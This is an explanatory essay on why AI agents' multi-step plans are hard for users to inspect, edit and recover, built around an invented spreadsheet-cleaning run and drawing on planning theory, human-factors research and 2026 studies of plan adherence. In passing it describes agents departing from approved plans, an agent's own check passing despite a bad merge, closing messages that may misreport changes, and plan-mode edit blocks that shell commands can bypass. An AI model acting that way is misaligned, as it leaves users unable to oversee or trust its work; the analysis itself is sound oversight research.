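# Why the multi-step plans of AI agents are hard for users to inspect, change and recover

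## How an AI agent makes, stores and shows a plan

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out with a software tool and reading the result. Each action, such as running a command, clicking a button or sending an email, is a tool call. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are agents that write and edit software, and companies also use agents to answer customers and issue refunds. A run is everything an agent does on one task, from the first instruction to the last message. Early in a run, many agents state a plan, which is a list of the steps to come, and many products show the user this list to read, approve or edit. The steps the agent then takes can differ from the plan. When the result is wrong, the user has to find the step that caused it, change what follows and undo effects that may already have reached beyond the computer,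 and a visible plan may not make any of this easier.

In an invented example, a sales manager gives an agent a spreadsheet of last quarter's orders and asks it to clean the data, total the sales by customer and email the result to the finance director. The agent lists eight steps. At step 3, it removes duplicate customers by comparing names instead of customer numbers, so it merges two different companies called Harbor Supply. No error message appears, and at step 8 the agent emails the wrong totals to the finance director.

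### Thought, action and observation

The basic loop of reasoning and acting comes from *ReAct* (2022) by Yao, Zhao and colleagues. In most earlier work, a model either reasoned in text without looking anything up or picked actions without writing down why.

At step t the agent has a context cₜ, which holds all earlier actions and observations plus the newest observation oₜ. It picks its next action aₜ using a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives each possible action a probability based on that context. Yao and colleagues expanded the set of possible actions A to include the set L of everything that can be written in language. An item âₜ from L, called a thought, only lengthens the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ), and the agent's next choice depends on this longer context. A thought changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation. In the spreadsheet run, the agent might write the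 thought that the customer list contains repeats, act by running a short script to merge them, and observe the script's output, "10 duplicates removed".

A plan in this design is just a thought that lists steps, and not every action comes with a thought. For question answering, Yao and colleagues had the model alternate thoughts and actions. For a text-based household game and a simulated shopping site, where a run can need many more actions, they left the timing of thoughts to the model. Some steps therefore have no written reason to read later. A person can inspect the thoughts that do exist, and Yao and colleagues also showed a person correcting the agent mid-run by editing one.

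A model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, keeps the history and determines when to pause for the user. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's harness. It sends the model a prompt that contains instructions, descriptions of the tools and the conversation so far. The model answers with either a request for a tool call or a message to the user. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model answers with a message, which ends the turn. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text, the harness eventually replaces the history with a shorter one, which engineers call compaction. In Codex, the shortened history includes an encrypted item that preserves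 the model's understanding of the conversation but that the user cannot read.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says the plain ReAct loop can lose context on longer tasks and does not reliably break the work into parts. Its ready-made agent, *Deep Agent*, therefore keeps the loop but adds a to-do list, a memory outside the message history, and subagents, which are helper agents that have their own contexts and return only a summary.

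### Writing the whole list first

In a plan-then-execute design, the agent writes the full list of steps before it takes any of them. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, studied an everyday assistant with this design on tasks such as booking flights and paying a credit card. The model first writes a plan with steps and sub-steps, then turns it into a sequence of tool calls. The researchers expected this separation to help users, but their experiment only partly supported that. They reasoned that users would have less to keep in mind if they dealt with planning and execution one at a time, and that users who had read the whole plan would know what each later action was for and could step in when one looked wrong.

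A plan written in advance has to leave some details open. For example, an agent that has not yet opened a customer file may reasonably list "Remove duplicate customers" as its third step without specifying which column it will compare. Agent designs differ in how much the plan can change as the agent learns more. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) distinguish a predefined plan, which the agent never revises, from a sequential plan, whose remaining steps it can revise after each result. They also describe a hierarchical plan, where a coordinating model splits the task into subgoals and passes them to workers, and a search plan, where the agent carries out several candidate plans and a judge picks the most promising run.

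Commercial products store plans in ordinary ways. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the programmer Ronacher (2025) found that a Claude Code plan is a text file with no further structure, which the agent appears to write with its usual editing tool. Once the user approves the plan, the agent reads the file back and starts work. The sample file in Anthropic's training lesson *Plan mode* lists the files that will change, the order of work, the risks, and the tests that will show the job is done.

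Codex has a tool, `update_plan`, for keeping a list of steps during a run. In the code change that introduced it, *Initial planning tool (#1753)*, the instructions tell the model to start with a few one-sentence steps, label each one pending, in progress or completed, and update the labels as it goes. The harness draws ticks and a progress bar from those labels. The bar shows the number of steps labelled completed divided by the total, and no code compares the labels with the work. In agcodex, a modified copy of Codex, the source file *plan_tool.rs* contains the function that receives the list. A comment above the function begins, "This function doesn't do anything useful." The function forwards the list to the screen and returns "Plan updated" to the model.

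Vaughan (2026) reports in *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In* that Codex later began to refer to the list during compaction as well, so that the model still has a record of which steps it has finished once the history is gone. Vaughan also reports that from 31 August 2026 new versions of Codex leave the tool off unless the user turns it on. Developers had connected Codex to outside task trackers, and the model would update one list but not the other. With the tool off, a plan that the user approved at the start no longer changes as the agent works through it.

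### Advice or control flow

A plan can be advisory text in the model's context, which the model may follow, skip a step of or replace with something new. A plan can also be control flow, in which case the model cannot start step 4 until the harness dispatches it. The two kinds can look identical on the screen, but much of what a user can expect from a plan depends on which kind it is.

Oota and colleagues built two systems around the same models and tools. In Plan+ReAct, the model writes a plan and an ordinary ReAct loop receives it as context. In Planning-as-Routing, the model selects the type of plan the task needs, and fixed code sends the task to a matching executor, a program that makes the run follow that structure. For example, the executor for hierarchical plans works through the tree of subgoals, dispatching them in the declared order for as long as its budget lasts.

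Anthropic's *Building effective agents* makes a related distinction between workflows, in which code fixes the path beforehand, and agents, in which the model directs its own process. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* describes a fully autonomous agent as one that decides which tools to use, in what order, and when to stop. Such an agent can depart from any plan it has stated. The executors of Oota and colleagues are a hybrid, since the model writes the steps and the code enforces only their arrangement.

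An agent may also follow an advisory plan less closely as a run goes on. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examine programming agents whose developers put a standard plan in the opening instructions: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. Nothing enforces that plan, and Liu and colleagues suggest that it may lose influence as error messages and file contents pile up after it, because language models are known to have trouble attending to earlier text. On three of the four benchmarks that Oota and colleagues used, fewer than half of the Plan+ReAct runs followed the declared steps in order.

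Enforcing the plan would not have kept the two Harbor Supplies separate, however. An executor can ensure that the agent removes duplicates at step 3 before it totals the sales, but merging by name satisfies that order. The plan does not specify which column to use to identify duplicates, so code that enforces the plan cannot control that choice.

Several products enforce a pause before the work begins. Anthropic's course states that Claude cannot edit files until the engineer accepts the plan. Ronacher had found a weaker restriction in the December 2025 version, where the editing tools stayed available and the model received repeated reminders to use them only on the plan. xAI's *Plan mode*, the documentation for a rival coding agent, describes a stricter block, in which the harness rejects edits to any file except the plan until the user approves. However, shell commands can still write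 to those files, and the block does not extend to subagents. None of these sources describes the user's approval as binding the agent to the steps. In Claude Code, the approved file goes back to the model as advisory text.

### What the user sees and what stays hidden

The trace is the record of a run that the product shows to its user. It may contain the plan, the tool calls as they happen, short summaries of the model's reasoning, requests for permission and the final answer, but none of these is guaranteed. For example, agents "may" share a plan under *Agent Plan*, the Agent Client Protocol's specification for passing plans to the programs that display them.

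Requests for permission have become rarer. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual setting in which Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions would start in auto mode, where a second model reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Merging customers in a local spreadsheet does not look like any of these. Permission requests return only if the agent asks for a go-ahead or the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

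Some important information never enters the trace. For example, an agent fills gaps in its instructions with defaults, such as its choice of the name column. GitHub (2026) has given its command-line agent, Copilot, a tool for asking the user follow-up questions and confirming assumptions before it writes code. This helps when the model recognises that it is making an assumption. The original Codex instructions, by contrast, were to stop for the user only when the model needed feedback on a change.

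Reasoning is often missing as well. The model may act without writing any reasoning first, and when it does write some, the product may hide the text. Bolin's sample of the data that passes through Codex contains a short summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted block with the rest.

Persistent state is the files, databases and outside accounts that keep the effects of an agent's actions. Bolin notes that the output of a coding agent is "not limited to the assistant message", because tool calls also change the user's machine. The closing message is text generated by the model, so it may describe those changes inaccurately or leave some out.

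### The spreadsheet run, step by step

In the invented example, the file holds 212 customer records. Nine are true repeats, with the same name and number as another record. Of the two Harbor Supplies, number 1047 bought goods for $18,400 and number 2210 bought goods for $6,150. The manager uses a product that shows the plan with ticks and a one-line note for each step.

| Step in the plan | What the agent does | What the manager sees | What changes outside the model |
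|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the spreadsheet | Reads the records and orders, including the customer numbers | Tick, "212 customer records found" | Nothing |
| 2. Standardise dates and amounts | Rewrites two columns in one format | Tick, "Formats fixed" | The file |
| 3. Remove duplicate customers | Runs a script that merges records with the same name and puts all their orders under the first number | Tick, "10 duplicates removed" | The file; customer 2210 no longer exists in it |
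| 4. Look for missing values | Finds none | Tick, "No gaps" | Nothing |
| 5. Total sales by customer | Adds up the orders under each number | Tick, "202 customers totalled" | A new sheet in the file |
| 6. Check the totals | Compares their sum with the sum of all orders | Tick, "Totals match" | Nothing |
| 7. Draft the email | Writes a summary and attaches the table | Tick and a preview | A draft in the manager's account |
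| 8. Send the email | Sends it to the finance director | "Done. I cleaned the data and emailed the totals." | A message in someone else's inbox |

Step 3 is the first mistake, meaning the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence available at that point, because the agent had already seen the customer numbers at step 1. The only clue on the screen is the figure 10, which helps only a reader who already knows that the file held nine repeats. Step 6 makes matters worse because moving orders from one customer to another doesn't change their sum, so the check passes. The manager then has another reason to trust a table that shows a single Harbor Supply with $24,550 in purchases. This is a silent failure, in which the run has failed but its final steps look correct.

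The manager might want to inspect the run, which means finding out what the agent did and why. Here that involves tracing a wrong line in the table back to the script at step 3, which the product's one-line notes do not show. The manager might also want to reshape the run, which means changing the plan or the remaining steps. Before the start, the manager could have changed step 3 to "remove duplicates by customer number". That edit takes a few seconds, but the manager would have needed to know that the question would come up. During the run, the manager could have interrupted the agent after step 3, before steps 4 to 8 ran.

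Recovering means returning to a correct state after the mistake, if possible without losing the good work of step 2. The manager could have the agent repair step 3 and whatever depends on it, roll back to a checkpoint (a saved earlier state), or discard the run and start again. Claude Code offers checkpoints, and Anthropic's documentation describes their limits. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each message from the user. The whole spreadsheet job followed from a single message, so the only checkpoint would be from before step 1. Rewinding restores files that the agent changed with its own editing tools, but not files changed by shell commands, and an agent would normally run a script like the one in step 3 from the shell. The manager would then need another copy of the spreadsheet to learn which orders had belonged to customer 2210. The finance director already has the email, so the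 manager can only send a correction.

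## Why planning theory and human-factors research predict the difficulty

To repair the spreadsheet run without restarting it, the manager needs to know which of the eight steps are still valid after step 3 changes. Researchers in automated planning, the study of how programs find sequences of actions that reach a goal, had solved a version of this problem for a robot by 1972. Their solution used information that is usually missing from an agent's to-do list.

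### What a robot's plan contained

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes how two programs worked together to control a robot that pushed boxes between rooms at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS made the plans, and PLANEX supervised their execution.

STRIPS represents the world as a set of facts, such as "the robot is in room 1". It describes each action by its preconditions (the facts that must be true before the action), the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. For example, to push a box through a door, the robot must be in the same room as the box, and the door must lead from that room to the target room. The action deletes the old locations of the robot and the box and adds the new ones.

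Suppose the robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. STRIPS finds a two-step plan: go through the door to room 2, then push the box into room 1. It also keeps a record of why each step will be possible. Fikes and colleagues stored this record in a triangle table, which has one column for facts that were true at the start and one for each step. Each row shows which facts will be available just before a given step and which earlier step supplied each of them. Marks show which facts the plan needs.

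PLANEX can use this table to work out what the rest of a plan depends on. Kernel i is the set of marked facts that step i and the later steps need but do not supply themselves. If every fact in kernel i is true, the robot can start at step i and continue to the goal. After each action, PLANEX checks the kernels from last to first and takes the step for the first true kernel it finds. For the box, the check runs as follows.

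| Kernel | What must be true | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the goal) | The box is in room 1 | The robot stops |
| 2 | The robot and the box are in the same room, which has a door to room 1 | The robot pushes the box through |
| 1 | The robot is next door to the box's room, which has a door to room 1 | The robot goes to the box's room |
| None is true | | STRIPS makes a new plan |

If the push fails and the robot and the box are still in room 2, kernel 2 is true and the robot pushes again. If somebody has already carried the box to room 1, the robot skips the remaining steps and stops. If somebody has moved the box to a room with no door to room 1, PLANEX calls STRIPS to replan. Fikes and colleagues noted that STRIPS typically needs to add only a few steps to return the robot to a point from which the rest of the old plan works. PLANEX can also substitute other doors and rooms in a plan,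 so a robot that meets a locked door may reuse the same steps to go through another room.

The spreadsheet plan could carry similar information. Step 5 totals the sales by customer, so each customer's orders must be under that customer's number. A harness could test this by counting the different customer numbers before and after step 3. The file had 212 records, nine of them repeats, so it held 203 different numbers before the merge, but it held 202 afterward. That mismatch would have stopped the run before step 5. A table of dependencies would also have shown that the date formats from step 2 could stay, and that the agent could not just rerun step 3 on the same file, because its first attempt had deleted the record for customer 2210.

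"Remove duplicate customers" contains none of this. A capable model can often work out what depends on what when asked, but the list doesn't record those dependencies, so the user has nothing to check the model's answer against.

Preconditions also have limits, because someone has to think of them in advance. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) point out that a person can perhaps put trousers on over shoes without violating any precondition, though it is rarely sensible. They also argue that planners of this type were designed as if matching a name in the plan to an object in the world took no work. Matching would be easy if every object had a bar code, but telling one suitcase from another at an airport takes effort and knowledge. The customer number in the spreadsheet identified each customer as a bar code would, but the agent matched on the name.

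Fikes and colleagues considered making a whole new plan after every step but rejected the idea because it would take too much computation. The ReAct loop comes close to doing this. The model chooses each action based on everything it has seen so far, so it can respond to surprises that no one wrote into a table. But the loop has no equivalent of the kernel check to establish whether the steps still on the user's screen lead to the goal from the current state.

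### Repairing a plan or making a new one

In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1995) tested mathematically whether fixing a plan that has partly failed takes less work than making another, as seems natural to assume. They studied STRIPS-style planning, starting with a plan Π that solves an old problem, a new problem with a different starting state or goal, and a number k. They asked whether some plan solves the new problem and keeps at least k steps of Π.

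When k is zero, this is just the question of whether the new problem has a solution, so repair cannot be easier than ordinary planning in the worst case. In general, the two are equally hard because both are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with problem size. No known algorithm solves every case of either problem in polynomial time.

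Trying to keep steps from the old plan can make replanning harder. Nebel and Koehler found a restricted class of problems in which a program can decide in polynomial time whether a new plan exists, but deciding whether the new plan can keep k of the old steps is NP-complete. That means a proposed answer is easy to check, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time. The problem remains NP-complete even if the starting state stays the same and only one fact in the goal changes. So a small change of mind by the user may require a large change to the plan, and the smallest sufficient change may be hard to find.

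These results concern the worst case, and Nebel and Koehler expected reuse to save time in some situations. The results also concern programs that must always answer correctly. Language models don't always do that, so the theorems don't predict how long it will take to fix a spreadsheet. On standard assumptions, they do rule out a quick general method for marking the largest reusable part of any plan before the new planning starts, so there is no guarantee that a "fix this step" button will leave everything else as it was.

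Repairing a plan can still be worthwhile because people may have built on the old one. Nebel and Koehler accepted this reason for cases where abandoning a planned step has drawbacks of its own. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) argued for keeping a new plan close to the old one and compared a repair program with replanning from scratch. Repair preserved more of the old plan and could also be faster. These results are compatible with the worst-case theorems because test problems need not be the worst cases.

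Fox and colleagues measured how close a new plan is to the old one by counting the actions that appear in only one of the two. Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues object in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning* that this count ignores order, so it treats "check the totals, then send the email" and "send the email, then check the totals" as identical plans. They suggest also comparing causal links, which record that one step supplies a fact that another step needs.

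Talamadupula and colleagues call the effort of comparing an old plan with its replacement "reverification complexity". For a planetary rover, part of that effort falls on the mission controllers who have to approve the change, and the sales manager is in a similar position. Changing step 3 to "remove duplicates by customer number" takes out one action and adds one, so the distance is two and the manager has one new line to read. A restart may produce eight differently worded lines. The short distance is also misleading, because steps 5 to 8 keep their wording but have to run again on different data. A manager who checks only the edited line has not checked the new totals.

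A repaired plan may also have to respect commitments, which are things that others now expect or depend on. In Talamadupula and colleagues' example, one Mars rover relies on a second to send its results to Earth, so the second cannot drop that step when its own plan changes. In the spreadsheet run, the finance director already has a table and may have used it. A good recovery therefore has to tell the director that the first table was wrong, a step that neither the original plan nor the edited one contains. An agent that restarts with no memory of the first run would send a second table with different figures and no explanation. Benchmarks of recovery measure how much work a restart repeats, but they would also need to count the confusion this causes.

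### Plans as maps

Planning researchers mostly treated a departure from the plan as something to correct. Suchman questioned the view of action behind this in *Plans and Situated Actions*, a 1985 report from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Suchman argued that a plan is more like a map than like a model of a DNA molecule, whose parts correspond to the parts of the molecule. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will be able to look around. The traveller can't tell from the map alone how it fits the surroundings, and has to work that out while using it.

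Agre and Chapman applied the idea to AI. In the view they call plan-as-program, a plan determines what its user does, and a simple mechanism carries it out exactly. In their alternative, plan-as-communication, following a plan is like following instructions in ordinary language, and the plan is "one resource among others in continually redeciding what to do". This second view describes an advisory plan in a model's context quite well, although it predates today's AI agents by decades.

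If plans work this way, an agent that departs from its plan has not necessarily made a mistake. The agent followed all eight steps in order and got the table wrong. If it had found at step 4 that some customers lacked numbers and had added a step to look them up, it would have followed its plan less closely but produced a better table. The low rate of plan-following that Oota and colleagues measured is therefore not enough to show how many departures were sensible. Judging that requires looking at what the agent had observed when it departed.

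Suchman's argument only partly excuses an agent that departs from its plan. A traveller who leaves the marked route is usually the one who bears the consequences, but a manager who approves an agent's plan is also setting limits on what it may do with other people's data and time. If the agent decides at step 8 to copy in the whole sales team, the manager has reason to object, however good the idea seemed in context. Some lines in a plan suggest a method and others are conditions of the user's consent, and an ordinary to-do list doesn't distinguish them.

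The map comparison also explains why reading a plan carefully may not reveal much. The manager approving the plan has only the map, while the agent has the terrain, which here is the file. Agre and Chapman found that the maker of a plan relies on understandings of everyday life that the people using it share. To the manager, "duplicate customers" obviously means the same company listed twice, but the script treats it as two records with the same text in one column. Both meanings fit the wording of step 3.

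### The arithmetic of long runs

People often use a simple calculation to explain why long runs fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. When p is 95%, that is about 66% for eight steps, 36% for 20 and 8% for 50. For an eight-step run to succeed 95% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right 99.4% of the time.

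The 95% figure is an illustration. The calculation also assumes independence, meaning that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another. This is doubtful because the steps in a real run share files, instructions and a history, and some tasks are harder than others. Analyses of recorded runs measure how much one mistake raises the chance of the next.

Without the assumption that mistakes are independent, if each of the eight steps goes right in 95% of runs, the share of runs with no mistake could be anywhere from 60% to 95%. It would be 60% if no run contained more than one mistake, because each step would then go wrong in a different 5% of runs, or 40% in total. It would be 95% if all the mistakes fell in the same 5% of runs, which would then go wrong at every step. The 66% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore near the low end. For the same accuracy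 per step, clustered mistakes leave more runs with no mistakes but put more mistakes in the runs that do go wrong.

The formula also assumes that no mistake gets fixed. An agent that notices and fixes half of its mistakes is effectively 97.5% reliable at each step, so its chance of completing eight steps correctly rises to about 82%. But one unfixed mistake may be enough to ruin the result. Seven of the eight steps in the spreadsheet run handled the data they received correctly, and the finance director still got the wrong totals. For users, the calculation is mainly an argument that accuracy at each step is a poor guide to whether a long run can go unchecked. It doesn't forecast how often a particular agent will fail.

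### The work left to the user

Research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, gives reason to expect that users will miss many of these mistakes. *Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) describes two gaps between a person and a system. The gulf of execution is the gap between what the person wants and the actions the system makes available. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the system displays and what the person needs to know to judge its state.

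An editable plan may narrow both less than it seems to. The manager can type a sentence to change the run, but this has an effect only if the agent acts on it. The manager can also read what the agent is going to do, but a description of intended steps is not evidence about the resulting file. In the spreadsheet run, the row of ticks makes it easy to see which steps are marked complete, but the state of the data is as hard to evaluate as before.

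*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) argues that Norman's account starts too late for language models, because it assumes that users have already formed a clear intention. The paper's "gulf of envisioning" covers not knowing exactly what the task should be, how to instruct the model to do it, or what output to expect. The manager had not thought about what makes two customers the same, and so had formed no intention that the plan could include. A text box doesn't help users make a change they haven't thought of, but a specific question from the agent might.

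People may also find more sense in a record than it contains. Suchman recounts an experiment by the sociologist Garfinkel in which students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor's answers were random. The students still found coherent advice in them, and when two answers conflicted, they assumed the counsellor had changed his mind or had some deeper purpose. Those students had good reason to expect advice, and a line in a trace differs from a counsellor's reply. Still, a reader who expects a competent agent could easily take "10 duplicates removed" as a sign that the agent had found ten duplicates.

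Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, studied the same problem in people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider the machine better at it than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. Operators lose skill when they stop practising, yet they have to step in when something unusual happens, which takes more skill than routine work. They also need time to understand the state of the process before they can act. Bainbridge noted that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the operator sees the problem only once it is serious.

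A spreadsheet is easier to supervise than a chemical plant because there is no physical danger while the manager reads, and a run can stay paused indefinitely. But the other difficulties remain. A manager who has not cleaned a customer list for a year may have forgotten that different companies can share a name. To intervene after step 3, the manager must also work out what the agent has already done, which may take longer than the agent took to do it.

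*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) treats checking an AI's answer as a choice in which people weigh the effort against the benefit. In five studies, 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. How often they accepted wrong answers depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. Explanations reduced this overreliance when they made the AI's answer sufficiently easier to check.

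Suppose a step has a 5% chance of being wrong, inspecting it would reveal the mistake half the time, and catching the mistake would save an hour. Inspection then saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 60 = 1.5 minutes on average, so the manager can reasonably skip it if reading the script takes five minutes. If catching the mistake would save five hours, the average saving is 7.5 minutes and the inspection is worthwhile. But the manager does not know these quantities and, when a step fails silently, has no sign that the loss might be large.

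On this account, overreliance looks more like a design problem than laziness. A product could reduce the effort of checking by showing "203 customer numbers before, 202 after" beside step 3, which takes seconds to read. A longer plan could increase that effort. The maze studies are only a partial guide, however, because the maze contained everything a participant needed to check the answer. A plan that a user reads before the run describes work on data that perhaps neither the user nor the agent has examined yet.

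### Common ground and control points

Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) have since restated these problems for language-model agents in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*. They list twelve challenges, based on their experience with such agents and on earlier research. Their central idea is common ground, a term from the study of conversation for what two parties mutually know and assume. The user has to be able to find out what the agent is about to do, what it is doing now, whether it has reached the goal and what side effects it has caused. The agent needs to know the user's goals and preferences, and the user needs a way to confirm that it has understood them.

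One of their examples is an agent that has to fix a bug in a shared code project. It might miss the unstated requirement that older programs keep working, leave test updates out of its plan, or remove an unrelated function. An attentive reader of the plan could notice the missing test updates, but probably not the missed requirement, which appears nowhere in the text, or the removal, which the agent never planned.

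Bansal and colleagues also warn that more detail can overwhelm the user, so it is only a partial solution. Very detailed instructions can even prevent the agent from trying another approach or recovering from a failure. They add that an agent can respond to the same request with different actions, partly because the model's output is random and partly because the agent's environment changes. This makes the usual remedy of starting again less reliable. A second run may avoid the first mistake by chance but make another at a step that went well before, so what the user learned by inspecting the first run may no longer apply.

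Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, propose that agents organise their work around control points, which are moments when the agent could take different paths, must make a trade-off, or is about to commit to something. The agent would put the choice to the user at each control point and handle the small actions in between by itself. Wang and colleagues contrast this with letting the user accept or reject the result only after the agent has carried out a complete plan.

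They also define a measure of how well such control works. An agent's run is a sequence of actions τ, divided into segments that each have a control point. The user makes a change u at one of these points, and the agent continues, producing a new run τ′. Steerability is the average similarity between τ′ and a reference run τ* that carries out the change as the user meant it:

S = E[sim(τ′, τ*)]

This measure captures users' actual control over the agent rather than their feeling of control, because an agent that accepts every edit to its plan and then works as before would score badly. It is difficult to apply because someone has to supply a reference run for each change and choose a measure of similarity. Two runs can take quite different steps and both do what the user wanted. Talamadupula and colleagues found a similar problem in comparing plans.

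Wang and colleagues similarly define verification as the agreement between a user's judgement of an output and the correct judgement. By this standard, a plan does not help if it makes users more confident but not more accurate. They are also sceptical of tests that an agent writes for its own code, because the user must then also check whether the tests capture the intention. Step 6 of the spreadsheet run was such a test, and it passed despite the bad merge.

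The proposal does not say how an agent should recognise a control point, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no principled method exists. Some control points are easy to find, such as "send an email", which a harness can identify from the tool the agent is calling and pause at every time. At that pause, the manager would have seen a tidy table whose totals had passed a check. It would have been more useful to stop at step 3 and ask whether to merge the nine records that repeated a customer number or the ten that repeated a name. A harness that looks only at the tool would have missed that step, because the agent was just running a script.

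## Analyses of agent runs: do agents follow the plans they show?

If the sales manager changes step 3 to "remove duplicates by customer number", the edit helps only if the agent follows it. Two studies from 2026 compared many recorded runs with the agents' plans. Liu and colleagues gave programming agents a plan that developers had written, while Oota and colleagues had models write a new plan for each task. In both studies the agents often skipped or reordered steps, although this did not always harm the result.

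### Scoring a run against its plan

Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness in which a model fixes bugs in real software projects. The bugs came from two public test sets, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The four models, all from 2025 or earlier, were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The total matches each model attempting 528 bugs ten times, once under each of eight plan settings and twice more under the standard plan.

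The four phases of the standard plan are navigation (N) through the code, reproduction (R), patching (P) and validation (V). In reproduction, the agent writes a test that fails because of the bug. A program labelled each action with a phase according to what the agent did. For example, a new test counts as reproduction before the first edit to the code and as validation after it. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels, and the agreement was almost perfect.

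Liu and colleagues used these labels to calculate three scores, each with a maximum of 1. Here m is the number of phases in the plan.

- Phase compliance is the share of the plan's phases that occur at least once in the run.
- Order compliance starts from the step at which each phase first occurs, listed in the order of the plan. The score is the length of the longest increasing subsequence of these numbers, divided by m.
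- Phase fidelity is m divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined. It falls when the agent does something that the plan does not include.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, which is the cube root of their product.

In one of the example runs, the agent wrote reproduction tests (R) at steps 1 to 4, read the code (N) at steps 5 to 7, tried to edit it (P) at step 8 and validated (V) at step 10. The first occurrences of N, R, P and V are therefore 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence, such as 1, 8, 10, contains three of these four numbers, so order compliance is 3/4. The other two scores are 1, and the overall score is the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91.

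In another example, the agent read the code at steps 1 to 3, patched it at step 4 and submitted the patch. Phase compliance is 2/4, and so is order compliance, because the missing phases still count in its denominator. Fidelity is 1, so the overall score is the cube root of 0.25, or about 0.63. Skipping a phase lowers both phase and order compliance, while swapping two phases lowers only order compliance.

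Neither agent fixed its bug, so a score of 0.91 does not mean that a run nearly succeeded. Even a run with a wrong patch can score 1, because the labels show only that the agent edited the code, not whether the edit was right. The spreadsheet run would also score 1, since the agent took all eight steps in order and no others.

### Changing the plan

Under the standard plan, Devstral-small usually went through the four phases in order but added actions of its own, such as running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easier bugs. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often skipped or reordered phases, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely.

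When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still went through much of the same sequence, probably because they had learned it in training. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent is following the plan it was given. Changing the plan and checking whether the behaviour changes too is more informative.

Such changes to the plan affected what the agents did in some cases but not in others. When the plan left out only the step of reproducing the bug, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently than they did with no plan. But when the plan moved that step to after the patch, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug before patching.

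All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and larger for the two DeepSeek models, even though the DeepSeek models had followed the plan less closely. A plan can apparently help an agent that doesn't follow it closely, perhaps by keeping the agent's attention on the goal.

The runs without a plan also fixed some bugs that the runs with the standard plan had not: 34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1. Much of this was luck, since the numbers fell to 4, 16, 4 and 7 after Liu and colleagues excluded bugs whose outcome varied when they repeated the runs with the standard plan. In the cases they read, the agent had followed the plan by writing a test to reproduce the bug, but the test was wrong, and the agent then kept changing its patch without success. With no plan, the same model skipped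 the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues suspect that a model may sometimes do this because the fix was in its training data.

Agents generally did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan. GPT-5 mini fixed far fewer bugs when the plan omitted validation, the phase in which it normally caught its bad patches. DeepSeek-R1's losses are harder to interpret because, when the plan omitted reproduction, on 349 bugs the model wrote tool calls in a format the harness could not run. The change of plan clearly disrupted the model, but those runs are weak evidence of how well it could reason about the bugs.

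Adding phases to the plan did not help either. One plan told agents to run the project's existing tests at the beginning and the end. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already did this, and their results fell only slightly, but DeepSeek-V3 fixed noticeably fewer bugs. Liu and colleagues think the long test output led it to focus on setting up the test environment. Asking for a summary of the changes at the end made almost no difference, except to DeepSeek-R1, which again failed to format its tool calls correctly. A user who adds a sensible-looking check near the start of a plan could therefore make the result worse, at least with models like these.

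Reinserting the standard plan into the context every five steps was the most useful change. All four models fixed more bugs, but the overall score rose only for DeepSeek-V3. The other three must have benefited in a way that the score does not capture. Liu and colleagues found that the reminders kept agents out of unrelated directories, but reading an unrelated file still counts as navigation in the score.

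With the reminders in place, the average scores were as follows.

| Model | Runs that fixed the bug | Runs that did not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.91 |

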